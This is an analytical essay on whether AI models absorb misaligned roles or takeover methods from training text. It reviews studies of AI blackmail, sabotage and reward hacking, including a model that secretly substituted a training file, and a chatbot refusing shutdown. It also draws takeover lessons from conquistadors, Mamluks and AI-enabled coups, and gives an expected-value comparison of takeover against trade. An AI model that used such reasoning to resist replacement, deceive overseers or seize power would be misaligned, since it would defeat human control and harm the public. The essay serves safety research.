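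In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered three explanations for this behaviour. Post-training might have rewarded it by mistake, training on other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or post-training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model acted on its own and used tools.

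In a related scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, although the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. This fits the idea that post-training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model relied more on its general picture of AIs when playing any other character.

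To change that picture, the researchers also trained a base model, which has only been through pretraining, on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. After the same ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not read the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection of documents about the constitution, combined with positive stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

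Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without it. Positive stories could reduce blackmail even if science fiction did not cause it. The researchers got even better results without any stories about AI. They used 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour across three scenarios fell from 22% to nearly zero.

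None of this training seems to have removed the model's ability to work out a method of blackmail. In an example of its reasoning after the advice training, the model still lists blackmail as its first option and explains how it could use the affair, but now rejects the option as unethical.

### Tracing answers to their sources

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried to find the particular passages behind a model's answers. They used the same kind of influence estimate as Ruis and colleagues' later study of mathematics problems.

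Researchers examined a reply in which a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential training passage they found was a scene in which HAL counts down to a rocket firing and pleads with its departing crew. The next described a man dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. Both passages were about a character close to the end of its existence, though neither closely matched the reply's wording. For a much smaller model, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops in America, had little in common with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing".

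The researchers also asked the chatbot for a plan to make a large number of paperclips, written from the viewpoint of a superintelligent machine. It proposed acquiring resources, building a huge factory and defending it from attempts to shut it down. Nearly all the influential passages were articles about the dangers of AI. The plan repeats the goals that a dangerous machine would have according to such articles, but includes nothing about how to defend a factory from a government.

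Grosse and colleagues reasoned that if the answers came from real planning, passages about complex plans should have been among the most influential, but they found none. They call this weak evidence against planning, because a planning skill could come from many documents that each had little influence. They also searched only part of the training data and did not analyse the effect of post-training.

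Other researchers at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents about a behaviour would produce it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by defeating the purpose of a task, for example by tampering with the test that grades it. They wrote documents claiming that Claude often does this but included no examples, so a model trained on them could change its behaviour only through out-of-context learning.

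A small Claude model called Haiku originally cheated on its tasks in 4.1% of cases. The rate was 7.2% after it read documents claiming that Claude cheats, and 2.9% after it read documents claiming that Claude never does. For the largest model in a separate series, the rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first kind of document and fell to 3.5% with the second. The next largest model showed no increase after reading that Claude cheats, and the researchers don't know why.

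One of their tests shows the difference between a role and a method. The model had to write a short program and could also see the grading code, which had a flaw and comments explaining it. Reading the synthetic documents raised attempts to exploit the flaw from 0.02% to 0.09% of cases. The prompt supplied the method, and the documents made the model more willing to use it. Models that had read the documents also wrote correct programs less often than models that had not.

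Documents can teach a method too, if someone writes them for that purpose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) discusses an experiment by MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave more widely. The model had first read documents describing ways to cheat the tests, which made it better at cheating but no more misaligned until reinforcement learning rewarded the cheating. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when other documents broke the association between cheating and being a bad AI. Uprising novels usually leave out workable methods, so they are more likely to affect a model's character than to teach it how to seize power.

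### Roles learned from human characters

*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that a model could take its role from accounts of historical power grabs, even though their characters are human. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another everyday advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

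The researchers then had simulated users ask the model for advice on subjects that did not appear in the stories. The model never gave harmful advice when the user remained polite, but when the user insulted it, it did so in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. GPT-4.1 could presumably already distinguish harmful advice from harmless advice, so it learned from the stories when to give the harmful kind.

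In other experiments, the model picked up habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and more often from people associated with elite universities than from others. The researchers conclude that a model learns most from characters who resemble the assistant it has been trained to be. If that also holds for histories, a courteous palace adviser who betrays a king might influence a chatbot more than the robots in *R.U.R.* do. But the researchers wrote these stories to convey a single habit and trained the model on little else. Histories of betrayal make up a small part of pretraining, and most of their characters behave in many different ways.

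### How much does post-training undo?

AI Futures Project has responded to the charge that its *AI 2027* scenario could help bring about what it describes. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It cites Claude, which mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator, and whose concern for animals is closer to the company's culture than to the average internet text. The group also expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to increasingly shape what models want. It worries more that this training will teach them to value success and treat rules as obstacles.

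AI Futures Project points out that the researchers added the reward-hacking documents after pretraining, which makes them far more prominent than ordinary web pages. Realistic post-training then removed almost all of the worst effects, including tampering with tests, though Hu and colleagues found that some milder effects remained.

The later work partly supports both sides. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the documents about misaligned choices did lasting harm only when the researchers added them late. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. If they are right about the gap in Claude's training, post-training outweighs pretraining in situations it covers, and pretraining matters more in unfamiliar ones, such as an opportunity to seize power.

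The amount of pretraining on a behaviour may also matter more when the behaviour is hard to learn. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used models trained entirely on artificial data, then taught them to misbehave at one narrow task. A form of misbehaviour that was easy to learn spread to other tasks about equally, regardless of how much of it the pretraining data contained. A harder form spread more when the data contained more of it, and a measure of its relative spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The artificial tasks were very different from politics, but taking power would also be hard to learn.

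A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong makes a different objection. In the commenter's view, a model that tries to take over because its training data led it to play that role would probably be role-playing only shallowly. It would not invent completely new methods or use all its ability, so it would be inconvenient, but people could probably stop it. The commenter is more worried about a model that concludes for itself that power would help it reach its goals.

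A model playing a role from fiction may be more capable than the stories suggest, because it could take its motive from them and its methods from its skill at programming. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI company that planned an experiment the models had supposedly objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it inspected the company's training program, found that it would accept a substitute file without checking it, and created one. It could not have taken that plan from a story, because the weakness existed only in this simulation. Nobody knows whether the model was playing a role, and in 12 of the 20 runs it remarked that the situation might be a test.

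Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, has done much to draw attention to the problem. He made the case in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), citing the HAL passage as evidence. In the comments, Bronson Schoen pointed out that Turner had left out the man in the desert. A model that had never read about HAL could still learn about self-preservation from people. Another commenter, Raemon, expected a much more capable system to rediscover deception on its own.

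Turner answered that he was worried that reading "AI deceives" might make an AI more inclined to deceive, and that he was not trying to keep models ignorant of deception. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" but says that the mechanism is probably real and that too little research has been done to know how much it matters. He had asked for experiments that scattered pessimistic text about AI through pretraining data. Tice and colleagues have since run a similar experiment and found only a small effect when the text was spread evenly.

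At least one case has been reported outside such experiments. According to Transformer, Anthropic found while training Claude 4 that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. The persona came from research transcripts, which lay out an AI's reasoning in far more detail than most novels do.

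### Could filtering remove the method?

If reading does teach a method, developers might prevent this by removing the relevant text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes how O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of pretraining data. Tice and colleagues, who used one of the resulting models as their ordinary model, cite it as evidence that careful filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical subject.

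The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggests that filtering training data may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It adds that the datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure of removing every harmful passage.

Although taking over a state is complex, the skills involved are harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. Dangerous biology depends on specialised facts, which appear mostly in technical documents that a filter can recognise. Much of what a plotter does is ordinary social behaviour, such as flattering people, bluffing, or judging whom to trust, and novels, letters, biographies and business advice are full of it. A model that had never read about a coup could still learn to persuade people from these texts.

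Filtering out political intrigue, war and business rivalry would also probably affect much more of the pretraining data than filtering out discussion of AI, which affected 9% in the study by Tice and colleagues. The model would know little about Julius Caesar or current events. It would lose details that it could not work out, such as which garrison joined a particular revolt, but a model with internet access could look them up.

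Filtering looks more promising for text about how AI companies monitor their own models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that without such text a model would have to work out for itself how to get around security measures. It would then be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. This material is more like the biology, because it is technical, fairly recent and written by a small number of specialists. It also contains specific information about an AI's own situation, which neither *Colossus* nor a history of Spain does.

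### An experiment that would test for method

Researchers could test whether uprising stories teach a method by continuing to train copies of one partly trained model, each on different text. One copy would train on uprising stories, and another on stories of similar length and style about AIs that are not in conflict with anyone. A third could train on histories of human power grabs. None of the texts would describe the task used to test the copies.

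The task should be harmless but require some of the same abilities. For example, a model might have to win a majority on a simulated committee whose members have private interests, while a rival tries to stop it. The researchers would tell every model to win within the rules, so that a model not inclined to seek power would try as hard as any other. In separate games, they would leave out this instruction and count how often each model broke the rules to win.

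| Compared with the model that read peaceful stories, the model that read uprising stories... | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| wins more often, but breaks the rules no more often | The stories taught a method |
| wins no more often, but breaks the rules more often | The stories taught a role |
| does both more often | The stories taught both |
| does neither more often | Any effect was too small to detect |

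The number of games needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If one model wins a share p₁ of its games and the other wins p₂, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model must play about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Researchers would need about 1,560 games per model to distinguish a 55% success rate from a 50% one. Simulated games are cheap, but two models can also differ because of chance in training, so the researchers would need to train several models on each kind of text. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch. At that price, five models for each of three kinds of text would cost about $525,000. Adding the stories late in training would be much cheaper, and late additions had a larger effect in their study. But their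 models were too weak for long tasks, so this experiment would need bigger ones.

If the uprising stories made no difference to success, that could mean the models can't learn methods from fiction, or that these stories contain no useful ones. To find out which, the researchers could write two more sets of stories, one in which the characters use a tactic that also works on the simulated committee and one in which they use a tactic that doesn't. If models won more often after reading about the tactic that works, this would show that they can learn a method from a story. The researchers could then conclude that the published stories contained no useful methods for winning over a committee.

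## Would lessons from human power grabs carry over to an AI?

A model could understand why past power grabs succeeded or failed and still misjudge its own chances, because an AI differs from every human plotter. It has no body, its developers can copy it or switch it off, and it runs on computers that people maintain. Guicciardini warned that even small differences between cases can make an example misleading, and these differences are large. Writers on AI risk have still looked for precedents, and two of these precedents show what might carry over.

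### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in the essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an AI might not need godlike powers to take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. All three men knew little about their opponents at first and had to deal with rivals on their own side.

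Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. He considers them suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI. He later read several histories and kept his main conclusion.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro presumably learned from what Cortés had done.

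This explanation fits the no-rehearsal argument better than it fits the essay's conclusion. Kokotajlo acknowledges that "presumably no AI would be experienced with world takeover", but suggests that greater intelligence might give the same benefits as experience. He adds that if the conquistadors had no such advantage in skill, his conclusion is stronger, because an AI would need less of an advantage too.

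Pizarro comes closest of the three to having learned from another person's power grab. He could not read, so he must have heard about Cortés from other people. But like Lenin, he also had practice, having lived in the Americas for more than twenty years and led two earlier expeditions down the Pacific coast.

The conquistadors also depended on local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allies took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies, who help win the next. This resembles Singh's account of coups, in which officers join the side they expect to win.

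An AI might gain allies in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and its advisers end up as the real rulers. An AI would also start small, as the conquistadors did. However, its opponents would have two advantages that the Aztecs lacked against Cortés. They would control the AI's power supply at the start, and they have been reading stories about AI uprisings for a century.

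Critics of the comparison argue that European diseases caused much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso and that Cortés was far into his campaign before smallpox mattered. However, the Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. An AI could benefit from a similar crisis, but would have to wait for one or cause one.

The cases could also reflect selection bias. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered the Americas without finding much, and that their members had died of starvation or similar causes. Those expeditions never met an empire, so they don't show how often a small force would lose to one. Kokotajlo did not know how many attempts had failed elsewhere.

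### The Mamluks

The conquistadors came from outside, whereas an AI would probably already be working for the people it turned against. Two writers on the LessWrong forum have therefore compared AI with the Mamluks, slave-soldiers who overthrew their rulers in medieval Egypt.

Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, mostly Turkic, trained them for years in warfare and administration, converted them to Islam and then freed them. These soldiers, called Mamluks, had no local relatives to favour, so rulers expected them to be more loyal than tribal allies or ambitious cousins. In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand for an elite regiment. He died in 1249, during a French invasion, and his widow and officials hid his death while the Mamluks helped defeat the French. When his son Turanshah threatened to replace the Mamluks' commanders, the Mamluks killed him. Mamluks ruled Egypt from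 1250 until 1517.

The comparison with the Mamluks is meant to show that loyalty instilled by careful training may not last once the servants' interests change. Like the Mamluks, an AI learns its behaviour from the people it will serve, and they give it more responsibility as it outperforms the alternatives. It might also have a similar motive to seize power, since developers regularly replace their models.

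As a precaution, the sultans had barred Mamluks' sons from becoming Mamluks and reclaimed each Mamluk's land for the state when he died. These rules made it harder for a family to build up power over generations, but they did not stop a regiment from acting together. After the coup, the Mamluks also controlled the purchase and training of new Mamluks. AI developers could make the same mistake if they retired each model after a year but let it train its successor.

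The comparison is weaker as evidence about skill. The regiment succeeded on its first attempt to overthrow a ruler, but its members had trained as soldiers for years and had just fought a war. They also already formed the core of the sultan's army, so they did not need to persuade anyone else to supply the force. Today's AI systems do not command an army, and developers can read much of what these systems write to one another.

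The Mamluks also needed other people after they won. Farmers still had to grow food and pay taxes, and the new rulers first governed in the name of al-Salih's widow and then of a child from the old dynasty. The two writers make the comparison partly as a joke, and they warn readers not to conclude that using AI agents is like owning slave-soldiers. They also joke that any AI with access to Wikipedia already knows the Mamluks' methods. An AI may know the story, but the Mamluks succeeded mainly because they were the army.

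### Replacing human supporters

Both analogies involve people who had to win or keep human support. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. The report is mainly about people using AI to seize power, but much of its reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself.

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. Forethought considers this one of the main historical checks on power. If AI systems did these jobs and were loyal to one person, that person could stage a coup without persuading anyone. Replacing only some of the soldiers could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

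An AI with its own goals could benefit in the same way. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves.

A plot would be much easier to keep secret if it needed fewer people. Suppose that each person in a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it beforehand, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five, it is about 10%. Replacing 45 of the 50 people with AI systems would remove most of the risk of a report, if the systems did not report the plot either.

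Copies of one AI system share the same training, though, so they are less independent than human recruits. If one copy would refuse to take part, the others might refuse too. If an inspector found a hidden goal in one copy, people would have reason to suspect them all. A plot among copies might therefore keep or lose nearly all its members at once, whereas a human plot is likely to lose a few.

An AI that could do without human supporters would have much less use for what Machiavelli and Luttwak wrote about choosing them, or for what Singh found about officers watching one another. It would instead need to know how automated forces behave in a struggle for control, whether they would obey, and how other AI systems would respond. History can't answer these questions, because nobody has seized a state without human supporters. Not needing them would give the AI an advantage that no human plotter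 had, but it would also make reading much less helpful.

However, Forethought says that all the main risks it describes require much more capable AI than existed in 2025. The risks from openly or secretly loyal systems also depend on governments and armies using AI widely. Until then, an AI would need people to operate weapons, repair power lines, enforce contracts and carry out orders. It would have to persuade or deceive some of them, so the old lessons about recruits who reveal plans and allies who change sides would still apply.

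| | Human plotters | An AI that depends on people | An AI with automated workers and forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Any recruit may talk | Human helpers may talk, and developers can check the AI's activity | Fewer people can talk, but finding one disloyal copy may expose the rest |
| Loyalty | Supporters may change sides | Human supporters may change sides | Depends on how developers trained the systems, with the same flaw possible in many copies |
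| Legitimacy | Officials and the public must accept the new rulers | People may refuse to obey an AI, so it may need a human to act for it | Matters less, unless people can still resist or cut off supplies |
| Physical force | Comes from soldiers | Stays in human hands | Comes from machines, if the AI can control them |

Machines could do some of these jobs for a long period while people do the rest. A lesson about winning over officers might still hold in an army with automated drones and human commanders. An AI would have to judge which lessons still applied, and it could not learn this from histories written before such armies existed.

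### Defenders learn from history too

Most of what an AI could read about power grabs is also available to people who want to prevent them. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. He counted 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

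Quinlivan uses "coup-proofing" to mean everything a regime does to prevent a military coup. He found that the three governments gave critical posts to people bound to the ruler by family, tribe or religion, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the military and each other. They also encouraged professional expertise in the regular army and paid for all of these measures. Saudi Arabia's second army, the National Guard, had bases between the capital and the regular army. When Iraq sent its Republican Guard to fight Iran in 1980, it kept part of the force back to protect the regime.

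Quinlivan suggests that Luttwak's handbook may have been more useful for preventing coups than for carrying them out, a possibility raised in the book's foreword. But he does not show that Asad or Saddam Hussein learned from it. He writes that the region's leaders developed their methods by trial and error, adapting the tools that had first brought them to power. Both men had also taken part in successful coups, so they had practical experience to draw on.

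A shortage of trusted people limited what rulers such as Asad could do. Asad relied heavily on his own Alawite community, which made up 12% of Syria's population. Men aged 20 to 39 were about 11.4% of the population, so even if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have supplied only about 13.7 people per 1,000 Syrians (120 × 0.114). Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by force during an internal conflict might take as many as 20 per 1,000. Loyal AI systems would remove this limit, which would help rulers prevent coups and also help plotters stage them.

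Coup-proofing seems to make coups less likely to succeed. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data from many countries and sixteen case studies to examine counterbalancing, the use of other security forces to offset the army. She found that it reduces the chance that a coup attempt will succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate different forces.

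However, De Bruin says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts and can provoke new ones. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing can end a run of coups and keep a ruler in office longer, but that the risk of a coup remains high. The effect of these precautions is hard to measure because rulers who fear a coup have more reason to take them.

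The best defence also depends on the plotters. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) point out that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities, so a measure that works against one group may not work against the other. Ülgül and Demir argue that a country with a strong military tradition, such as Turkey, needs several kinds of coup-proofing at once. Saddam Hussein eventually lost power to an American-led invasion in 2003, and Asad's son to a rebel offensive in 2024, rather than to coups.

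Defenders have learned similar lessons from fraud. In 1938 investigators discovered that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported millions of dollars' worth of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had relied largely on the company's documents. The following year the American accounting profession made it standard practice for auditors to observe inventory counts and to ask customers directly what they owed. Anyone who later learned from the case how to fake inventory would also have faced auditors who went to see it counted.

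A published method loses value because opponents can prepare for it. Suppose a method works 60% of the time against an unprepared opponent and 10% of the time against a prepared one. If four in five opponents are prepared, it works in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%, of cases. A reader who took the 60% figure from a history book would overestimate the method's chance of success threefold.

Old methods still sometimes work because preparation is expensive. A defender gains from preparing only if

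chance of an attempt × reduction in its chance of success × loss if it succeeds > cost of preparing

If preparing lowers an attempt's chance of success by 50 percentage points, and the defender would lose 100 times as much from a successful attempt as from preparing, then preparing is worthwhile only when the chance of an attempt is above 2%. As attempts become rare, defenders have less reason to prepare, and the old method becomes useful again. Defenders may also neglect a check they know about. Madoff's fraud lasted for years even though examiners could have asked an outside clearing house whether his trades existed.

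People who want to prevent an AI takeover also lack experience of one, but they can borrow from older defences. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that nobody could stage a coup by corrupting one supplier's products. This resembles counterbalancing, and De Bruin's finding suggests that a second system helps only if it would resist the first. Forethought warns that it might not if all the suppliers had used AI from the same project to design their products.

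Defenders can also rehearse openly. Forethought suggests that AI companies have a team try to get round the company's own safeguards under realistic conditions. Such a team can fail, write down what went wrong and try again. An AI planning a takeover could not do that without risking discovery, so the more its opponents practised, the more it would have to rely on reading to make up for its own lack of practice.

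### Trading instead of seizing power

History also includes people who gained wealth and influence without seizing power. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, argues that AI systems are more likely to trade, compromise and work within existing law than to violently take over the world.

His first reason is competition. Wealth, military power and business revenue are usually spread unevenly, but one person, country or company rarely holds more than 80% of the total. Barnett expects many AI systems with different goals and sees no strong reason to assume they would unite against humans, even if some were copies of one another.

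His second reason is that fighting is wasteful and risky. If people were too weak to threaten a powerful AI, it would also gain little by defeating them. A simple calculation shows when that argument holds. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability p and destroy a share w of everything worth having. If it failed, the AI would get nothing. A bargain would give the AI a share s, and the bargain would last with probability r. Taking over then has the higher expected value only if

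p(1 − w) > rs

With p = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the left side is 0.4, so an AI that could securely obtain half of everything by trade would do better to trade. But if it expected only 1% from trade, it would do better to attempt a takeover, even with a 2% chance of success. An AI that disliked risk would need better odds to attempt one.

Barnett's critics mainly dispute the terms of the bargain. They point out that groups with military power have often confiscated the property of groups without it, so an AI might not trust people to let it keep what it earned. It might also expect developers to replace it soon, which would give it a reason to act while it still had an advantage. Barnett accepts that replacement is a serious problem and suggests giving AI systems legal rights so that they would have less reason to revolt. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at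 perhaps 10%, and thought it might be considerably higher in the very long run.

A model that reads widely will also find evidence for compromise. Spain's political parties agreed on a democratic constitution in 1978, three years before Tejero stormed parliament, and most company mergers happen without a hostile bid. An AI that estimated its own chance of success from recorded coup attempts would probably be too optimistic, because the records leave out abandoned plots and the people in charge have read about the successful coups. But if it corrected that mistake, it might decide to bargain now and try to seize power later, when it depended less on people.
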